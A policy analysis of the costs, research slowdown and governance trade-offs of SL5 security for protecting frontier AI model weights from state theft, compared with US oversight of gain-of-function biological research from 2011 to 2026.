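| Isolated network | Encryption devices, staging area | Screening of incoming data | Internal network |
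| Weight enclaves | Bandwidth limiters, rewritten software | Testing and signing of code | Computers |
| Buildings | Shielding, sealed rooms, secure entrances | Guards and inspections | Land, power, cooling |
| Staff | Vetting system | Repeat vetting, monitoring, escorts | Basic background checks |
| Chips | Design work with the manufacturer | Extra cost of each new generation | Most of the chip price |

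If a $20 billion facility included $14 billion of computers, power and cooling that the developer would have bought anyway, security would add only $6 billion. With the same $1 billion of annual running costs, SL5 would cost $1.6 billion a year over ten years instead of $3 billion. That is still twice the $0.8 billion it saves in the earlier example by preventing leaks to lone attackers. If the government built the facility in addition to the industry's own data centres, the whole $20 billion would be extra.

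The only other public estimate is much higher. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, or $10 billion a year for a company that spends $30 billion. Ladish had worked on security at Anthropic, but said that his estimate was not well calibrated. It is probably too high for today's largest developers, because shielding and guards do not become ten times as expensive when a company buys ten times as many chips. Staff costs, however, do grow with the number of researchers.

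Delaying a data centre's opening could cost more than building its physical defences. Financial modelling by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that how soon a data centre gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. Security work that delayed the opening would reduce returns in a similar way. If $20 billion of chips with a useful life of five years sat idle for six months, the owner would lose about $2 billion of their value.

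Planning early would reduce this cost. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some cannot be added later. But developers can't just build to an established standard, because the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used ones were not written with AI training in mind. The first SL5 facility will probably be finished behind schedule, and the ones after it should cost less.

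### How much slower research would become

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much SL5, or anything close to it, slows AI research. The only evidence is remarks from people who know the work.

Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, gave the best-known assessment of how security affects research in *The Checklist* (2024). He described ASL-4, the level above Anthropic's current ASL-3 protections, as roughly the most the company could adopt without heavy interference in its research and products. SL5 would presumably go beyond that limit. Bowman's view carries some weight because he knew the research, but it is two years old and he did not quantify "heavy".

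Small companies might suffer most. Christopher Painter of METR, who advises developers on their safety policies, recalled hearing that a company of about 30 people might have to halt its research and move everyone to security work (Painter, 2025, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*). He was discussing advanced security in general, so SL5 would require even more.

The missing number can matter a lot. For example, if a developer spends $15 billion a year on research and a 5% slowdown wastes 5% of that, the slowdown costs $750 million a year.

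| Effect each year | 5% slowdown | 20% slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending wasted | $0.75 billion | $3 billion |
| Total cost of SL5, with the earlier $3 billion | $3.75 billion | $6 billion |
| Progress lost | 0.6 months | 2.4 months |

In the earlier example, SL5's benefits from all sources came to $3.5 billion a year, $0.5 billion more than its cost. A research slowdown of just over 3% would cancel that margin. If biological risk were the only reason for SL5, a slowdown of about 5% would cost as much as SL5 saves by preventing leaks to lone attackers, even if someone else paid to build and run the facility.

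The same trade-off can be measured in lives. SL5 prevents about 100 expected deaths a year in that example. Suppose a future model would lead to medicines that save 2,000 lives a year. Each year of a 5% slowdown would delay those medicines by another 0.6 months, which would lead to about 100 deaths. With a 20% slowdown, medicines that save only 500 lives a year would be enough to cancel the benefit. This comparison tends to overstate the harm from SL5, because another developer might supply the medicines first and clinical trials often delay new drugs more than a lack of ideas does. Still, a government should count the delayed medicines, because even a fairly small number of lives saved by them could cancel SL5's benefit.

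A slowdown would also reduce the American lead over China, which 80,000 Hours put at six and a half months. A 20% slowdown would eliminate the lead in under three years if Chinese developers kept their present pace. But PJ Media's *China's $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026) quotes the American agencies' September advisory, which describes distillation of American models as the core of Chinese companies' strategy. If the advisory is right, slower American progress would slow the Chinese companies too.

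State-grade security may be less of a burden once AI does much of the research. One reply to *The Checklist* argued that developers need at least SL5 when AI multiplies their research output more than fivefold. At a fivefold speedup, a 20% slowdown would still leave research four times as fast as without AI. But a rival with weaker security would be faster, so competition would still discourage a developer from being the first to adopt SL5.

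Developers could replace these guesses with a measurement at little expense. A company could ask several research teams to work under draft SL5 rules for three months, using a harmless model, and compare their output with that of similar teams under normal rules. This would not measure the loss of people who refuse to work under such rules, but with enough teams it should distinguish a 5% slowdown from a 20% one.

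### What a government can supply

AI companies may need government help to screen and monitor their staff. A private company can check only the records that the law lets it see, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough to find someone recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Employment and privacy laws in US states such as California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. Nevo suggests exceptions to employment law, for which there is a precedent in nuclear regulation.

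Government vetting can also slow research. According to AI Frontiers, a standard background check can take months or years, and by one count nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China. Investigators might be unable to clear many of them. Losing them could slow some teams more than all the rules about code and buildings combined.

Companies also lack a realistic way to test their defenses against states. Ladish points out that a hired testing firm cannot lawfully plant spies or threaten people, as a state can. Nevo therefore wants the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. He also wants intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign plots against AI companies and to speed up security clearances so that the companies' key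 staff can receive it.

Government involvement is deepest when the government owns the data centres. Nevo models his government-owned data centres on the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He thinks nobody is likely to build a highly secure AI data centre without government support.

These arguments show that a company could not easily reach SL5 alone, but not that officials would do the job well. Ladish notes that intruders have hacked the NSA and the FBI, and that Chinese spies stole plans for the F-35 fighter partly through less secure contractors. He thinks the best defensive engineers work at technology companies, which pay more than governments can, so he recommends a partnership between the two.

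Vetting staff can create another target for spies. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* describes the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management, which exposed the security clearance files of more than 20 million federal employees. The files recorded debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which a spy could use for blackmail. The SL5 draft would have companies collect similar information on a form modelled on the government's. The companies would need to protect those files almost as carefully as the weights.

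### How much control the help requires

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways for government and industry to improve security. It draws on interviews and on seven American sets of security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

| Approach | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|
| Law that binds every high-risk developer | High | High |
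| Conditions for selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements, but the pattern is plausible. Only the first approach binds unwilling developers, and Mitch and colleagues consider it the best defence against states.

So far the American government has stayed near the bottom of the table, far short of running a developer's security. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that asks developers to give officials access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary. In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), that offers basic recommendations.

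Deeper government involvement would give officials new kinds of power. An agency that grants security clearances could threaten to withdraw them from researchers who criticised the government or wanted to warn the public. If test results were secret, outsiders could not tell whether the money had bought any protection. If the government owned the only buildings where the best models could run, it could decide which companies and scientists used those models. Ladish supports government involvement but worries about exclusive government control of such a powerful technology and wants ways to hold officials to account.

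Some kinds of government help carry more of this danger than others. Agencies can test a company's systems by attacking them, warn it about spies and help vet its staff without owning anything. A developer that accepted only this help would keep its buildings and decide who used its models. A right to appeal clearance decisions to an independent body would limit abuse of the clearance process, and publishing a summary of each test would let the public see whether security was improving. Abuse would be harder to limit under government ownership, because the officials who broke the rules might also control access to the evidence.

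### Building the ability without switching it on

The Task Force offers a compromise to developers worried about these drawbacks. It wants them to be ready, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Until they switch it on, researchers would keep their internet access and customers could keep using the models.

The six-month promise would cost more than it sounds. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) allows six to 12 months to put in place the 262 controls it proposes for SL3, a far lower level. A developer could reach SL5 as quickly only if it already had the shielded buildings, suitable chips and vetted staff. It would therefore avoid the slowdown and some running costs while it waited, but little of the construction cost. Keeping the promise would cost more than the $2 billion of designs, staff and pilot facilities in the earlier example,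 which would still leave three years of building to do.

| What the developer pays for now | Time to reach SL5 | Costs it mainly avoids while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Designs, key staff and a pilot | About three years | Construction, slowdown, most running costs |
| Buildings, chips and vetted staff | About six months | Slowdown, some running costs |

The faster option makes most sense for data centres that companies will build anyway, since they can add sealed rooms and shielding at the design stage. For a separate government facility, the slower option wastes far less money if the danger never arrives.

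Even six months may be too slow for a model that already exists. At the 30% annual chance of theft in the earlier example, a state has about a 16% chance of taking the weights in that time. An intruder might also have entered the network years earlier, and cutting the internet connection would not recover anything already stolen. A developer should therefore switch SL5 on before training a model that may need it, based on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

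A company deciding whether to switch on SL5 would have good reason to find the evidence insufficient, because it would lose customers and research speed the day it did so. An advance commitment tied to a published test result would make it harder for the company to dismiss the evidence.

### Whether SL5 would stop a determined state

Thiergart and colleagues claim only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable states. They do not know whether private vetting can be good enough, whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand such an attacker, or whether suitable chips will arrive in time. They also ask whether a company's own certification of its buildings provides much assurance.

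Others are more doubtful. Painter notes a debate about whether a company can keep a state out or only delay it. Ladish believes that advanced states can get into almost any target, but have to choose among them because attacks are expensive. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers an investigation which found that neither data centres nor AI companies could currently prevent a state from stealing weights.

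The most encouraging evidence concerns the narrower task of running finished models without training them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for this purpose. Each would be divided into strictly separate parts, some of them joined by devices that physically let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that critical components behaved as designed. RAND considers this possible today with proven technology, but the software would rarely change, connections would be limited and few people could enter. RAND therefore recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they would not suit most other uses.

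SL5 looks achievable for a model that does little and changes rarely. It is much less certain for a laboratory where hundreds of people train new models every few months. This is a problem for the biological argument, because a finished model spends its first weeks or months in such a laboratory, and a single theft in that time would be enough to lose the weights.

Even if the weights never left the developer's systems, others could still distil the model. For biology, distillation matters most if it passes on specialised skills, and the September advisory says that the Chinese company DeepSeek targeted "domain-specific functions". A developer can prevent distillation of its most capable model by keeping it off the market, but doing so sacrifices the income and medical research that the model would have supported.

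Imperfect SL5 would still be useful, since a state that needs five years and a billion dollars to steal one model will steal fewer of them. But in the earlier example, if SL5 stopped half as many thefts as expected, its combined benefits would fall well below its cost, even if it didn't slow research at all.

Test attacks could narrow this uncertainty, though slowly. If four quarterly attacks all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. To show that it was below 5%, a facility would have to withstand 59 attacks in a row, which would take nearly 15 years. Officials would learn more from how far each attack got and how soon the guards noticed it, but a government would be least willing to publish those details.

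## What oversight of dangerous biological research shows about acting on disputed evidence

American officials have restricted dangerous biological research since 2011 without agreed estimates of the danger. Their main concern has been dual-use research, which has good aims but results or products that could also cause serious harm. The hardest cases are gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger properties. Most are harmless, and the dispute is over those that could make a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread. Supporters of protecting model weights against states can cite this history as a precedent for acting before a risk is proven, while critics can point to the useful research that the rules delayed.

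### From a publishing dispute to a funding ban

H5N1 avian influenza killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it in the early 2000s, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan reported that they had made versions that spread more easily among mammals. They wanted to find warning signs that health officials could look for in natural viruses. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* traces both projects to a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, so the government had paid for the work before it considered whether anyone should publish it.

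The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, asked the teams to hold back their papers because the details might help someone make a weapon. Secrecy could achieve less because some of the information was already public. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that Fouchier had presented his work at a conference, and that the changes in his virus all existed in nature, though not in a single strain.

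In early 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted more than eight months. In March the board reversed its advice and supported publishing revised versions of both papers, which journals printed that year. The board had seen the new drafts and heard more about the benefits, but nobody had measured how likely misuse was.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House went further and paused funding for certain gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a process for reviewing risky proposals one by one.

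A May 2024 policy combined the rules for dual-use research and for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days.

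President Trump's order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), says only that high-risk biological research could endanger American lives. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), goes much further, saying that laboratory incidents "likely caused" COVID-19, which scientists still dispute. A possible future pandemic would have been enough to justify the order without that claim, and people who reject the claim may now distrust the order too.

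In June 2025, NIH began terminating some foreign projects and suspending other work that met the order's definition. The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It bans federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and sends borderline proposals to an independent review body. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director called the ban the first explicit prohibition.

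Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, although another passage of the policy gives them until January. NIH promised in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) to lift the suspension once the guidance and the review body were in place. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still showed the flagged projects as paused and listed no NIH guidance on the policy.

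| Restraint | Expected length | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' voluntary pause, 2012 | 60 days | More than eight months | The researchers' own decision |
| Federal funding pause, 2014 | Until a policy review finished | About three years | A new review process |
| NIH suspensions, 2025 | Until a new policy, due within 120 days of the order | More than 17 months so far | Still in force in late November 2026 |

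Better evidence about the size of the risk did not end either of the earlier pauses. The 2014 pause ended when officials finished a procedure, and the present one should end the same way. This weakens the argument that restrictions on AI do little harm because a developer can lift them in a day. A developer can, but whoever lifts a restriction takes the blame if something goes wrong. If a restriction expired unless someone renewed it, the people who want to keep it would have to act.

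### Why the estimates differed by a factor of millions

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate the danger of creating new pandemic viruses. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, reproduces Daniel Rozell's summary of their result, which put the chance of causing a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year of such work in one high-containment laboratory. They estimated that the pandemic would kill between two million and 1.4 billion people. The summary gives the expected toll as 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, but the lower figure looks ten times too high, since 0.01% of two million is 200.

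Fouchier started from the same data and calculated that his own work would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range implies one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, so the two results differ by a factor of at least three million.

The health department currently values each death at $14.1 million, so even the corrected low figure of 200 deaths comes to $2.8 billion for each laboratory-year, enough to rule out almost any experiment. Fouchier's rate and the worst toll of 1.4 billion deaths give about 0.04 deaths a year, or $600,000. An expected-value calculation can therefore support closing the laboratory or letting it operate, depending on whose probability is used.

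The two estimates differ mainly in how much they reduce the risk to allow for safety precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied the accident record of existing laboratories, while Fouchier lowered the risk to reflect the special precautions in his own laboratory. Multiplying several such reductions produces a tiny number. In an invented example, seven precautions that each stop nine failures in ten would cut the risk by a factor of ten million if they failed independently. But if one accident in 1,000 defeats all seven at once, perhaps because a tired worker skips several steps, they cannot cut the risk by more than a factor of 1,000. That reduction would lower Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate to one pandemic in one million to ten million laboratory-years, a rate still thousands of times higher than Fouchier's.

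Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, challenged Fouchier's calculation in a published reply. He and the journalist Edward Sylvester had already raised a wider problem in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (2014). They noted that 22 virologists wanted to extend the work to another avian influenza virus, and that no international rules existed for deciding whether such projects should go ahead. Even if Fouchier was right about his own laboratory, a government also has to consider less careful laboratories that take up the same research.

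The accident record is too limited to settle the argument. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports 639 possible releases in the United States between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. That is reassuring, but with only 11 cases, the true chance of an infected worker infecting someone else could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. A pandemic virus would also spread more easily than most of the pathogens in the record.

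The same paper counts 1,362 high-containment laboratories in the country in 2008, which implies roughly one infection per 870 laboratory-years. At that rate, each infection would need a 9% to 87% chance of starting a pandemic to produce Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The comparison is only rough, because far fewer laboratories did this particular work. But it does show that their estimate depends mostly on how far a virus would spread after an accident, which nobody can learn from accident records if the virus has never been released.

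Estimates of how well SL5 would work could be wrong for the same reason Fouchier's may have been. A developer might multiply the small chances of getting past the network isolation, the locked rooms and the limits on outgoing data, and conclude that theft is nearly impossible. But a recruited engineer who knows all three could defeat them together. Testing each barrier separately would miss this, so test attacks should include someone with inside access.

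### What the commissioned assessment could measure

During the 2014 pause, NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to independently assess the risks and benefits of the research. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report its main result, a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range has the same upper limit, but for a single laboratory instead of the whole country. If ten laboratories did such work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for the country would be ten to 50 times Gryphon's.

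Gryphon estimated that a laboratory outbreak of ordinary influenza strains would kill between four million and 80 million people. Combining the two ranges gives between 80 and 80,000 expected deaths a year. The assessment therefore ruled out a figure like Fouchier's for the field as a whole, but the remaining range was so wide that a government could reasonably choose either a ban or better training.

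Accidents were the easiest part of Gryphon's assessment to quantify. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk, but that risk depends on what hostile people would attempt, which laboratory records don't show. Gryphon described the benefits but did not quantify them, so a government could not determine from the assessment whether the research was worth its risk.

The advisory board used the assessment and concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The White House issued guidance along those lines in January 2017, but set no numerical limit on risk. The assessment mainly helped officials separate the worrying experiments from the rest, which they could do even though its estimate was far too uncertain for a cost-benefit test.

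The pause could have produced better data as well as a better procedure. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) drew on their experience at Gryphon to call for more basic research on preventing laboratory accidents. If a government had spent the three years testing how often trained workers make particular mistakes, it could have narrowed at least the dispute over safety precautions.

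### What the definitions caught

The 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus, but it also halted work that officials had not meant to stop, and NIH exempted some projects before the pause ended. Critics thought the review process that followed was too narrow, because only a handful of projects ever went through it. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* argues that better safety rules need a more precise definition of which experiments are worrying.

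The 2026 policy drops the list of named pathogens and applies to any biological agent. It bans work likely to produce one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, if the result could seriously harm society. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the broader scope and the separate review of borderline cases, because no list can anticipate everything that biologists might do. The broader scope is an advantage, since a list omits any dangerous pathogen that nobody has made yet.

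But scientists cannot easily tell what the policy forbids. It bans the dangerous category outright, although reviewers are asked in a footnote to weigh the potential medical benefits against the harm. Lipsitch has long wanted stricter control, yet Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes his warning that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall called it an attempt to chill all research related to infectious disease. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a fear that limits on carefully regulated work will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

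The suspensions so far give some support to Gronvall's concern. According to Huxiu, they have stopped 40 projects since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. They also stopped some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. Forty projects halted for 17 months amount to about 57 project-years. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so even a small delay to a useful treatment could lead to many deaths, though most research projects never produce one.

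The policy's definition of "potential" is more careful than its other wording. An experiment has the potential for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". This doesn't require high confidence, but it excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. The standard falls between Anthropic's "cannot rule out" and "more likely than not". Developers could use a similar standard to decide when to begin the expensive stages of weight security, so that dangers experts consider remote would no longer trigger them. They would need a rule for cases where experts disagree, because Lipsitch and Fouchier would probably have given opposite answers about the same experiment.

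### Who had to prove what

Between 2011 and 2026, the burden of proof moved from the people who wanted restrictions to the people who wanted to do the research, although estimates of the risk hardly improved. In 2011 the government was already funding the work, and the advisory board had to justify holding it back. The 2014 pause reversed this by stopping funding before anyone had proved the experiments too dangerous. Under the 2026 policy, every lead scientist who applies for federal life-science funding must declare in writing whether the work might fall under the ban, and the university must certify the application. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists report no concern. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

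Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, gave the main argument for moving the burden of proof to the scientists. They drew on the Nuremberg Code, a statement of ethics for experiments on people, which allows research that endangers life only if its benefits are large enough to offset the risk and cannot be obtained by safer means. The public bears the risk of a laboratory escape without having agreed to it, so it is fair to ask the scientists to show that they need the dangerous version of the experiment.

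The same reasoning applies to an AI developer, whose shareholders gain from a model while strangers would suffer in a pandemic. The first question is whether the model needs to be trained on the most dangerous biological data, and the question of security comes second. If a version trained without that data would help medical researchers nearly as much, the developer could build that one, and the biological case for SL5 would largely disappear. If the dangerous knowledge can't be separated from the useful knowledge, the developer should have to show that its protection is adequate. It could not reasonably be required to prove that no state will ever steal the weights, because nobody could prove that, just as no virologist could prove that an accident will never happen.

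### How far the precedent reaches model weights

Publication and theft are both irreversible, but a developer cannot choose when a theft happens. In 2012 the journals could hold the influenza papers while the board reconsidered, and the delay preserved every option. Weights that already exist can be stolen while their developer deliberates, so the journals' successful delay is a poor guide for that developer.

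A pause in research is more like delaying a model's training than protecting a model. A model that nobody has trained cannot leak, just as an experiment that nobody has done cannot release a pathogen. Anthropic's recent delay in training its next model was partly a pause of this kind. A delay can begin at once, whereas a secure facility takes years to build, but a delay also withholds all of the model's benefits. If a government wanted developers to wait three years for an SL5 facility, the delay would last as long as the funding pause that began in 2014 and would affect a much larger industry.

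The closest biological counterpart to SL5 is the high-containment laboratory. Safety rules require sealed rooms, filtered air and trained staff before anyone handles the most dangerous pathogens, even without proof that a particular sample would otherwise escape. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports 38 laboratories at the highest containment level worldwide in 2010 and 2011. These laboratories are a better precedent for supporters of SL5 than the funding pauses, because governments accepted a large fixed cost to guard against a rare catastrophe.

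Even this comparison is weak, because everyone agrees that the viruses in such laboratories can kill, while the danger of an AI model's biological knowledge is disputed. The buildings also protect mainly against accidents, so a laboratory that is excellent at stopping leaks may still have no defence against a government prepared to spend a billion dollars on a theft.

The government's legal power also differs between the two fields. The American rules on biological research work mostly through grants, which universities can hardly do without. The U.S. Government policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work, would need new legislation. But an institution that takes federal life-science money must also look for risky work paid for by others and report it every year. A government could similarly make AI contracts conditional on the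 supplier protecting all its advanced models, including those it never sells to the state. That would give the government far less power than NIH has over a university, since a developer with tens of billions of dollars in private revenue could give up the contracts.

The 2026 policy also does not extend to AI itself. It covers plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer, but exempts purely computational research unless foreign entities of concern take part. The White House science office will set up a group to monitor work involving both AI and biology. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey, in a *Nature* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, propose that the rules for dual-use virology take account of risks from AI. Their proposal concerns how AI changes the danger of laboratory work, so it offers little help in deciding how to protect a model.

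Pannu and colleagues apply the precedent more directly in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025). Inglesby, who produced the 2014 estimate with Lipsitch, is a co-author. They argue that decades of experience with dual-use research can show which abilities of biological AI models deserve attention, and that developers should concentrate on those that could lead to harm on the scale of a pandemic. That is a sensible lesson to draw from definitions that included slow-spreading, treatable diseases. They also want developers to test for these abilities before deployment, which is early enough to inform a decision about release. Decisions about protecting the weights from theft would require earlier tests, on partly trained models, because a state could take the weights before the developer had finished evaluating them.
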